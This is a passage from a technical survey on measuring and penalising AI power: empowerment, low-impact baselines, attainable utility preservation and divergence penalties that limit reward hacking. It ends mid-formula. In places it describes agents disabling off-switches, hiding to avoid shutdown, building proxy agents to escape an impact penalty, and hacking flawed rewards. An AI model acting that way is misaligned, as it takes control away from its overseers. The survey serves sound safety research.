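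Salge and colleagues then calculated how much empowerment each kind of agent would have had in a world that another kind had rebuilt. The climber's world gave the flyer less empowerment than it gave the climber, and the flyer's world gave the climber little. Neither agent had any reason to harm the other. Something similar could happen if AI systems rearranged the economy to suit themselves, although the agents in this study never met.

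Earlier work on groups was mostly encouraging. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) conclude from this work that agents coordinate spontaneously when each maximises its own empowerment, because shared information increases what each can influence. Salge and colleagues describe a 2007 case in which agents could sense how many others were nearby. The agents clustered because they needed others nearby to get different readings from the sensor.

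*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives the most direct evidence of one agent limiting another. Shah, Polani and colleagues joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic cord. Each agent controlled the force at its own pendulum's hinge, and its empowerment depended only on that pendulum's angle, with a horizon of 1.3 seconds. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the cord restrained the weaker one. When the two were similarly strong, both could swing upright together, but each then generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated the other.

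The stronger agent had no explicit reward for restraining the weaker one. But under the formula, another agent's freedom reduces its empowerment, because each agent treats the others' actions as noise in its own channel. For example, an agent whose bell-shaped signal is 15 times as powerful as the noise has a capacity of 2 bits. If a neighbour's unpredictable actions make the noise five times as powerful, the ratio falls to 3 and the capacity to 1 bit. The agent could regain the lost bit by holding the neighbour still or making it predictable. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* similarly suggests that an agent's empowerment can stay high if others behave in regular or submissive ways, and that competing agents may have to defend the places where they have the most control. The pendulum experiment doesn't show whether the stronger agent gained from restraining its neighbour or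 restrained it only as a side effect of standing upright.

In a group of equals, by contrast, no agent dominated the others. Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at a constant speed and tend to turn the same way as their neighbours. With that tendency alone, the whole flock ended up moving in one direction, and average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

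Shah and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 study by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose agents maximised the number of different views they could reach and formed a cohesive flock with a shared direction. Each agent's score in that flock depended on its own heading, so the choice of sensor may matter a lot.

Shah and colleagues also tried agents that maximise someone else's empowerment. When the right-hand pendulum maximised the left-hand one's empowerment, the left-hand one could get upright with much less force of its own. Even agents that cooperate perfectly can concentrate power in one of them. In a flock of 100, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up and gave up their freedom of direction.

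These results depend on strong simplifications. The calculation treats actions as small disturbances to a system that otherwise runs by itself, and each agent chooses its next action as if the others will do nothing. Agents that anticipated one another might cooperate more or fight harder.

### Empowerment combined with a task

Many reinforcement-learning researchers are interested in empowerment as an aid to exploration. When rewards are sparse, an agent may get no reward until it reaches the goal, and it may never get there by acting at random. A bonus for empowerment gives it something to aim for before it finds the goal.

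In an early experiment on the pole task, Jung and colleagues compared an agent driven by empowerment with RMAX, a standard algorithm that explores thoroughly while it learns to minimise a penalty set by the researchers. The empowerment agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 attempts of 500 steps each, while RMAX needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely its grid divided the possible states. RMAX ended with a somewhat lower penalty. The gap in speed probably overstates the benefit of empowerment, because the empowerment agent could also generalise from a few observations, while RMAX had to visit each part of its grid.

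*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) reports a more even comparison. Three agents used the same learning algorithm in small grid worlds with doors and keys, and differed only in their bonus. The first had no bonus. The second had a bonus for observations unlike those it had seen before (novelty). The third had a bonus for how much its latest action helped to predict the next observation, a rough substitute for empowerment with a horizon of one step. The table gives the average number of steps, over ten runs, before each agent reliably solved the task. A failed run counts as ten million steps.

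| World | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Empowerment-like bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Two rooms, a key and a locked door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| A corridor with a key behind one door and a ball behind another | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

In the first world, both bonuses helped greatly, and novelty worked best. In the second, the differences were not statistically significant. In the third, the empowerment-like bonus was fastest by a modest margin. Massari and colleagues conclude that empowerment may drive exploration, which is a fair reading of these mixed results.

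Garg and colleagues' 2026 method performs similarly in larger worlds, with a discount factor that gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. They used their estimate of empowerment as a bonus while an agent learned to cross a maze, push a ball or move a cube. The estimates were high at junctions, low in dead ends, and lowest at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent to a random place. The bonus improved learning in five of nine combinations of task and data, and made little difference in the other four.

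The design of Garg and colleagues' empowerment bonus matters for the comparison with power-seeking. They expected that rewarding empowerment at every step could keep an agent in a high-empowerment state when it should move on to its goal. They therefore based the bonus on the highest empowerment reached at any point in an attempt, so that the agent lost none of it by leaving that state, and they reduced the bonus to zero by halfway through training.

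## Divergence from a baseline: power as a difference from what would have happened

Researchers who train agents with empowerment add it to the reward. Most measures of divergence from a baseline began as something to subtract. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to give a powerful AI a simple goal, such as making paperclips, without listing everything it must leave alone. They proposed that it should maximise

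U = u − μR

where u is how well the AI does its task, R is how much it changes the world, and μ is how heavily that change counts. With a suitable R, the AI would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave things much as they were.

To calculate R, the designer has to choose a baseline to compare the world with and a deviation measure that turns the difference into a number. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats these as two separate choices. Anyone who wants to measure a system's power without training it has to make the same two choices.

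### Three baselines and a vase

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. Suppose an owner has put a vase on a conveyor belt to scrap it, and the vase will break when it reaches the end. Once it breaks, the world can't return to its starting state, so a robot on an unrelated errand receives a larger penalty. The robot can prevent this by taking the vase off the belt, against the owner's wishes. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their version, the robot removes a dish of sushi from a belt carrying it to a hungry customer. An auditor who used this baseline to measure power would make a related mistake by attributing to the robot everything that anyone had changed since it arrived.

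The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. Under this baseline, the robot isn't penalized if the owner scraps the vase, since the vase would have broken anyway. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue the vase, and it is rewarded for taking it off the belt. The task lasts 20 steps, the vase would have broken at step 4, and the robot loses a point for every step in which the vase is intact but the baseline vase is broken. If the robot leaves the rescued vase somewhere safe, it loses 17 points. If it collects the reward and then puts the vase back, so that the vase breaks at step 6, it loses only 2. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting.

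*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction to remove this incentive. At each step, the baseline is the world in which the agent took all its earlier actions but skipped the latest one. The robot is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it does so. After that, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back.

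Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a second vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, so a direct comparison finds little harm. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had skipped its latest action, so the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer compares a forecast that starts from the world with the latest action to one that starts from the world without it, and the vase breaks only in the first. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing, because the forecast assumes that it does nothing after leaving the ground.

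Turner and colleagues point out that choosing a baseline means assuming something about how the world comes to suit people. Using the starting state means assuming that the world already suits them. Using inaction means assuming that processes already under way will make it suit them if the agent does not interfere. Using stepwise inaction means assuming that people and other processes keep adjusting to whatever the agent does.

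### Why the faults trade off

Victoria Krakovna has argued that avoiding one of these faults makes it harder to avoid another, because an agent sometimes ought to undo what it has done. Suppose a robot has to go shopping and opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. With a stepwise inaction baseline and a forecast of later effects, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it.

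In Krakovna's other example, a car has to accelerate to start moving, and if it then does nothing, it runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The penalty for hitting the pedestrian applies when the car accelerates. After that, the collision is part of the baseline, so braking would count as a departure from it.

| Baseline | Rewards stopping other people's changes | Rewards putting the rescued vase back | Gives a reason to close the door |
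|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction since the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | No |

The robot should undo an effect that was only a means to its task, such as the open door, and preserve an effect that was the point of the task, such as the safe vase. The starting-state baseline gives the right incentive in both cases, but it also rewards interference. Neither inaction baseline distinguishes between the two effects. Krakovna proposes returning to inaction since the start and using the task reward to protect the result. In the vase example, the designer could give the robot 2 points for every step the vase is safe, instead of a single reward for the rescue. The robot would still avoid 15 points of penalty by putting the vase back, but it would now lose 30 points of reward.

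Lindner and colleagues doubt that rewarding the finished state is enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with the finished task. Some tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares its plan with doing nothing during that period. The shopping robot would close the door, but it would have no incentive to reverse changes it made long ago. Reversing them could be harmful if people had since made plans around them. They also describe a penalty that increases when the agent moves away from the baseline and decreases when it moves back, so the total depends only on where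 the agent ends up.

Someone who measures power without training the system doesn't create any of these incentives, but they still have to decide which past effects to count. An AI that acquires one more permission every day is never far from where it would have been if it had skipped its latest action, but after a year it may be very far from where it would have been if it had never acquired any. Stepwise inaction is therefore useful for judging single actions, but an estimate of accumulated power needs a baseline that goes back to the start.

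### A person acting without the AI

Doing nothing is a strange baseline for a system that already controls something. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so a stepwise baseline doesn't penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper by Krakovna and colleagues, describes the baseline as what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor effective. The baseline is meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. The paper leaves open how to choose it.

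One solution is to remove the agent from the baseline. For the car, this probably means that a person is driving. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they suggest sending the "on" signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. They would also seal the AI in a box so that people couldn't see whether it was running, because people might behave differently if they knew.

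*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses as its baseline a world in which nobody deploys the agent, and in its examples people go on improving that world. In a small grid world, where a number represents how much people value the future, the baseline is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state of the grid when the agent might arrive and 3.7 from the improvements people would make afterwards. An AI that froze the grid in its initial state would therefore leave people well below this baseline, even though its divergence from a starting-state baseline would be zero.

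The baseline can also be more specific. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer chooses a reference action or takes one from a baseline policy, and the agent is penalised for its rate of harm relative to that action. For office software, the reference can be what the user authorised. By that standard, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised side effects in 15.2 percent of runs by language-model agents.

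An AI's divergence from a world without it depends on what would replace it. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that if the "on" signal failed, the designers would probably try again. Competing products can also serve as replacements. Suppose five companies offer nearly identical assistants, and anyone who lost one would switch to another. Each assistant's divergence from a world without it would be near zero, even if the five together had transformed how people make decisions. Measuring their combined power requires a baseline with none of the five.

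### From distance to attainable utility

Once we have a baseline, we need to measure how far the world is from it. We could describe the world by a list of features and add up the differences, but the result would then depend on which features we chose. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so alter the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If we measured how much mass ends up in a different place, this would count as a far larger change than killing everyone on Earth.

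Another approach is to ask how hard it would be to get back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of the average of γᴺ

where π is a policy, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. The unreachability of the baseline is 1 minus its reachability from the current state. If γ is 0.9 and the agent needs two steps to restore the baseline, the score is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the agent can never restore it, the score is 1, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to break something then has no reason to limit the damage.

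Relative reachability fixes this by considering every state, and not only the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here sₜ is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all |S| states s. The score is the average loss of reachability. Suppose a room has three vases that an agent can break but can't mend, and we ignore discounting and the agent's own position. Each vase is either intact or broken, so the room has eight states, all of which are reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states, for a score of 0.5. Breaking two leaves two, for a score of 0.75, and breaking all three leaves one, for a score of 0.875.

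This measure distinguishes small losses from large ones, but not by much. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one scores 0.5 and breaking all of them scores just under 1. This happens because the measure weights all states equally, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about.

They also considered penalising a fall in empowerment, but rejected the idea because empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can bring about, not which ones. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same.

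Turner and colleagues measure changes in what an agent could achieve. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

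where ∅ means doing nothing. To make the result comparable between situations, Turner and colleagues can divide it by the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing, Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅). They then multiply it by a weight λ and subtract it from the task reward.

Suppose one auxiliary goal is to keep a vase intact and another is to be near a door. After doing nothing, the agent could collect 10 points for the first goal or 6 for the second. If it walks through the vase, it could collect 0 or 7. The penalty is 10 + 1 = 11, which scales to 11/16, or about 0.69. The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one people care about. In small grid worlds, even randomly generated goals were often enough to prevent side effects.

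The extra point for being closer to the door counts as a deviation too. Turner and colleagues count gains because they want their agent to accept correction, even though a more able agent could be more useful. If an agent expects someone to switch it off unless it acts, hiding increases what it could achieve for almost every goal. A measure that counts only losses, such as relative reachability, would give hiding a score of zero. Because it counts gains, change in attainable utility is the closest of these measures to the ordinary idea of acquiring power. The formula is still in use, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates it with a designated baseline action.

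The formula can still give a small penalty for a large gain in power. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down permanently unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step is worth 250 points. Doing nothing then is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is the difference of 1 point, even though the action decides whether the agent survives. The penalty is much larger if the formula compares forecasts that extend past the shutdown.

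Another loophole comes from measuring only what the agent itself could achieve. Naiff and Goel review Armstrong's argument that an agent penalized for becoming more able could build a second agent and let it gain the power. The second agent's abilities don't count toward the first agent's score unless the first agent controls it. Comparing states of the world instead of one agent's abilities avoids this loophole.

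### Comparing probabilities of outcomes

The measures so far mostly compare one state with another, which works badly when small causes have large and unpredictable effects. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Eating apricots instead of biscuits leads the voter to choose Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. The world with the AI ends up very different from the world without it, but it would be strange to call the AI powerful, because many other trivial events could have had the same effect. If nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots, Alice's chance of winning was about the same with and without the AI.

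Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend comparing probability distributions that average over everything the agent didn't influence. They also warn that the better an agent can predict the consequences of its actions, the more of its ordinary actions will appear to have a large impact. An AI capable enough to know what apricots would do to the voter really could choose the winner. The probabilities have to reflect what the AI knows, because an evaluator who knows less will underestimate its power.

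Armstrong and Levinstein's own formula compares distributions. They describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as the same if all these facts match. The impact is then

R = max over w of |P(w | on) − P(w | off)|

where w is one combination of facts. This has a serious weakness when the description is so detailed. Suppose that without the AI the world would end up in one of a million combinations, all equally likely, and that with the AI it ends up in one of a million completely different combinations, also equally likely. No single probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is tiny although the AI has changed everything.

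Total variation doesn't have this weakness, because it adds up the changes across all outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the same example it equals 1, the maximum.

KL divergence gives more weight to outcomes that were rare in the baseline. Suppose an AI raises the chance of a blackout from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The total variation is 0.009, the same as if the AI had raised a coin's chance of landing heads from 0.5 to 0.509. The KL divergence from the baseline is about 0.02 bits for the blackout and 0.0002 bits for the coin, a ratio of nearly 90. This weighting may help detect unusual risks. But if the AI does anything that was impossible in the baseline, the KL divergence is infinite, even for a trivial change such as creating a log file with the AI's name on it.

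The log file is also a problem for total variation, because if the file always exists with the AI and never without it, the total variation is 1. An analyst can avoid this by leaving the file out of the description of the world. This merges outcomes that differ only in the file, which can lower the total variation but never raise it. Divergence therefore depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes, as empowerment does, and it also needs a baseline.

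### What a system does and what it could do

Penalties for side effects usually apply to what an agent actually does. Oberman wanted to know how much harm an AI adviser could do if it chose its advice as badly as possible, and defined its power as

Dev = sup over σ of TV(f with σ, f without the adviser)

Here σ is a policy for giving advice, f is the person's occupancy measure, and "sup" means the highest value that any policy can reach or approach. The baseline is the person's default behaviour.

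In Oberman's model, a person follows the adviser's recommendation some fraction of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If they follow it in one step out of five, the adviser can change the probabilities of their next action and state by at most 0.2. It reaches this limit whenever it recommends something they would never have done by default. The occupancy measure has to include actions. If a person stops writing their own letters but stays at the same desk, a measure that recorded only their location would put the adviser's power at zero.

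When effects last, the total change is larger than the change at each step. Suppose a person would stay in their job by default, and the worst possible advice gives them a 1 in 20 chance of quitting for good at each step. The change per step is only 0.05, but with a discount factor of 0.9, they spend only about 66 percent of their discounted time working as before, so the total variation is about 0.34. Oberman proves a general limit for changes of this kind. With the same discount factor, a person can lose at most half of the greatest possible value from a change of 0.05 at every step.

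Dev is a reachable divergence. To get the realised divergence, we replace the worst policy with the one the adviser actually follows, so the result can never be higher than Dev for the same baseline and outcomes. The gap between them can be as large as 1, the maximum. Suppose a person does whatever their adviser recommends, and the adviser always recommends what they would have done anyway. The realised divergence is 0, but the reachable divergence is 1 if the adviser could have them do something else at every step. Oberman says of such an adviser that its kindness doesn't restore the person's control, since they couldn't resist if the adviser changed its behaviour.

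The two quantities also need different kinds of evidence. A developer could estimate realised divergence by giving an assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves. Estimating reachable divergence requires searching for the most disruptive policy. Any policy that testers find gives a lower limit, but failing to find a dangerous one doesn't show that none exists. Realised divergence is better for judging what an AI system has already changed, while reachable divergence is the better guide to what could happen if the system's goals turned out to be bad.

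### Objections to the measure

One objection is that the baseline is a modelling choice, so the analyst partly decides how powerful the AI is. Oberman replies that this problem disappears at the moment of deployment, because the baseline is then the person acting without the AI, which someone could in principle observe. This reply is good for one person and one adviser, but it gets weaker as AI spreads, because a person who doesn't use an assistant still works with colleagues, reads news and applies for jobs in a world where others do.

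The baseline can also drift, because people who rely on an AI may lose the skills they had without it. Oberman accepts this as a limitation, since his measure always compares what a person has lost with the original person. Suppose a driver could find their way on 9 trips out of 10 before they started using a navigation app, and on only 6 out of 10 after two years with it. If they now follow the app completely, it could make them fail on every trip, so its reachable divergence is 0.9 against the original driver and 0.6 against the driver as they are today. Updating the baseline would make the app look less powerful because the driver had become more dependent on it. Oberman replies that the loss of skill strengthens his warnings, because resetting the relationship between a person and an AI doesn't bring the skill back.

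Another objection is that the measure counts the ability to wreck things as power. Oberman replies that he is measuring a threat, but this defence covers only the AI's power. He measures a person's power by how much value they can guarantee themselves whatever the AI says, so being able to ruin their own life adds nothing to it. He argues that using one measure for both would either credit the AI with the person's own resourcefulness or miss advice that changes nothing today but closes off options.

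Measures that ignore value cause more problems when used as penalties. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. It might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. But ignoring value also has an advantage. Naiff and Goel point out that people with opposite values can agree that invading a country is a large change, even if they disagree about whether it is good.

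The most important objection for safety is that total variation depends on how likely a change is, not how much it matters. A 10 percent chance that someone orders tea instead of coffee has a total variation of 0.1, and so does a 10 percent chance that a power station explodes. Oberman's defence is that total variation gives a guarantee for anything a person might value. If we rate every state and action from 0 to 1, a total variation of 0.1 between two occupancy measures means that their average ratings can't differ by more than 0.1. This guarantee holds but is weak, because it limits only the worst case and doesn't show how close the actual change is to that limit.

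An alternative is the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of probability moved by the distance it moves. If an explosion were a million times as far from normal operation as tea is from coffee, its score would be a million times as high. Oberman objects that his model doesn't supply these distances, so someone would have to specify them first.

Marklund and colleagues get a scale of severity by bringing in what people value. They add a second reference point, the value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, this could be a world of randomly chosen blocks where a city used to be. A system's performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

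V ≤ η × (value of the unrelated future) + (1 − η) × (value of the baseline)

η is close to 0 if a robot knocks over a vase, because the outcome is only slightly worse than the baseline, and close to 1 if an AI destroys everything people have built. The scale can give surprising results when people would have improved things a lot on their own. In the grid world, the unrelated future is worth 0 and the baseline is worth 7.8, so an AI that froze the grid at 4.1 would be nearly halfway to a complete catastrophe without having destroyed anything.

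## Experiments with penalties for deviating from a baseline

To test a penalty, researchers subtract it from an agent's task reward during training, then check whether the agent still does the task and leaves other things alone. The first tests used gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. Later tests used larger games, simulators of traffic and disease, and language models that write code.

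### Boxes, sushi and vases

Krakovna and colleagues combined each of three baselines with each of three deviation measures. Two of their worlds contain the conveyor belts with the sushi and the vase. In a third, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or a slightly longer one by pushing it to the side, where the agent could still move it. The table shows which agents did something undesirable when the measures gave less credit for states that take longer to reach.

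| Baseline | Deviation measure | Pushed the box into the corner | Took the sushi | Put the vase back on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | No | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction since the start | Unreachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction since the start | Relative reachability or attainable utility | No | No | Mostly |
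| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | No | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | No | No | No |

The box results depended only on the deviation measure. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the original arrangement, so the unreachability measure gives both routes the maximum penalty. Agents with the other two measures took the longer route, because the shorter one leaves the box in a corner, which puts more states out of reach.

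The sushi and vase results depended mostly on the baseline, as expected from the arguments about interference and offsetting. Unreachability of the starting state passed the sushi test only because the agent couldn't restore that state whatever it did, so the penalty never changed. Relative reachability with a baseline of inaction since the start also passed all three tests if it counted only losses and ignored delays. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it then incurs no penalty that the agent could offset by putting the vase back.

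These results show each penalty at its best, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each one, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the weight that scored highest on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A developer who had such a measure could train the agent on it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna suggests starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent begins to work. She warns that too large a step could skip the range in which the agent is both useful and careful.

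### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. Their auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions that gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. The worlds tested whether the agent would wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet that was moving towards someone.

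The full method, which used a stepwise inaction baseline, forecasts of later effects, and a penalty for gains as well as losses, produced the best outcome in all five worlds. An agent with no penalty wedged the crate, bumped into the person and disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. The agent blocked the pallet and disabled the switch when the baseline was the starting state, put the vase back when the baseline was inaction since the start, and disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the same design choices, so the experiment is better evidence for those choices than for attainable utility as a measure.

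Random goals can protect a crate because, once the crate is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the crate is somewhere else, and some of those states have a high value under almost any random goal. Five random goals were enough in the crate world.

These worlds had only dozens of states. SafeLife is a much harder test. It is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that can move and create or destroy cells. Wainwright and Eckersley, who introduced it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), thought relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

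Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and they used its observations to train a network that compresses each view of the game into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain after each action, and another 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty.

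The tasks rewarded the agent for building grey patterns or removing red cells. None of the rewards depended on the green cells, so the side-effect score measured how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares the penalised agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Task reward compared with no penalty | Side effects as a share of those with no penalty |
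|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, with fewer green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey patterns, with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The 28 percent figure probably makes the penalty look more effective than it is. In separate runs on other levels of the same task, the penalised agent got 98 percent of the reward with just over half the side effects. The researchers also tested agents mostly on levels used in training.

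Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It had fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation on two tasks where little changed unless the agent acted, but it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward.

Turner and colleagues could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, even though more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the penalty's weight, which rose to 0.1 during normal training. Raising it well beyond 0.5 produced an agent that never moved.

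### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback usually compare it with an earlier version of itself, because doing nothing would be a poor baseline. They reward the model according to a learned estimate of what people like, and subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the earlier model's replies. Without the penalty, the model may learn to get high scores for replies that people would dislike, which is a form of reward hacking.

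*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied this kind of penalty in general. Its baseline is a trusted policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. An action-level penalty compares what the new policy and the trusted one would do in the same situation. An occupancy-level penalty compares their occupancy measures, so it also covers the situations each policy leads to.

The difference matters because small changes in actions can add up, as with the advice that might lead someone to quit their job. In one simulation, the policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the flawed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one, its actions differ little at any moment, but because glucose carries over from one moment to the next, the patient's level ends up far outside the healthy range.

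Rare actions that can't be undone have a similar effect. Suppose a trusted policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking such an action at each step, and a new policy has a 1 in 100 chance. The KL divergence between their actions is only about 0.02 bits per step, but after 100 steps the trusted policy has a 10 percent chance of having taken the action, compared with 63 percent for the new policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for occupancy-level penalties that use the chi-squared divergence:

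χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

This grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy does something that was rare under the baseline. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the baseline, this formula uses the ratio itself, 1,000, while KL divergence uses its logarithm, log₂ 1,000, or about 10.

Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true reward under the trusted policy. Measure each reward's gain over the trusted policy in standard deviations. Then

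true gain ≥ (1/r) × [flawed gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

With a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 1.5 in the flawed reward and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If the policy moves further from the baseline and χ² rises to 9, the lower limit falls to about −0.38, so the true reward may have dropped. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no action-level penalty can give such a guarantee.

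The experimental results agree with the theory. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best version and weight of each penalty.

| World | Trusted policy | No penalty | Action-level penalty | Occupancy-level penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
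| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy-level penalty did better than the action-level penalty in all four worlds. In the glucose simulation, it closed about 86 percent of the gap between the trusted policy and training on the true reward, while the action-level penalty closed none of it. In the pandemic simulation, the occupancy-level penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap. As in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, choosing the best penalty weight required knowing the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

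When a chatbot gives a single reply, there is only one step, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models to use tools over many turns. Developers now train agents this way, and an action-level penalty is a weaker safeguard for these agents than it was for chatbots.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found a limit to the occupancy-level approach too. In four gridworlds, they took a trusted policy, a policy that hacked the reward, and an ideal policy trained on the true reward, and looked for a penalty weight that would rank the ideal policy above the other two. In one world, where the agent should collect diamonds but can flip a switch that makes rocks worth ten points instead of minus one, no weight worked in any of ten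 runs. In the other three worlds, the share of runs with a suitable weight varied from none to all, depending on the divergence and on how the policies mixed in random actions.

The ideal policy can be as far from the trusted one as the hack is. A penalty weight high enough to rule out the hack then also rules out the improvement. But Opryshko and colleagues only ranked finished policies and didn't train any with the penalty. A policy that deviates less than the ideal one might still beat the trusted one, as happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato world.

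### A weight that adjusts itself

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati replace the fixed weight with one that changes after every step. They also replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that score actions. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a designated safe action. The weight λ then changes as follows:

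new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.1 and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. The weight therefore stays level when one action in ten does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over T steps is at most

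α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

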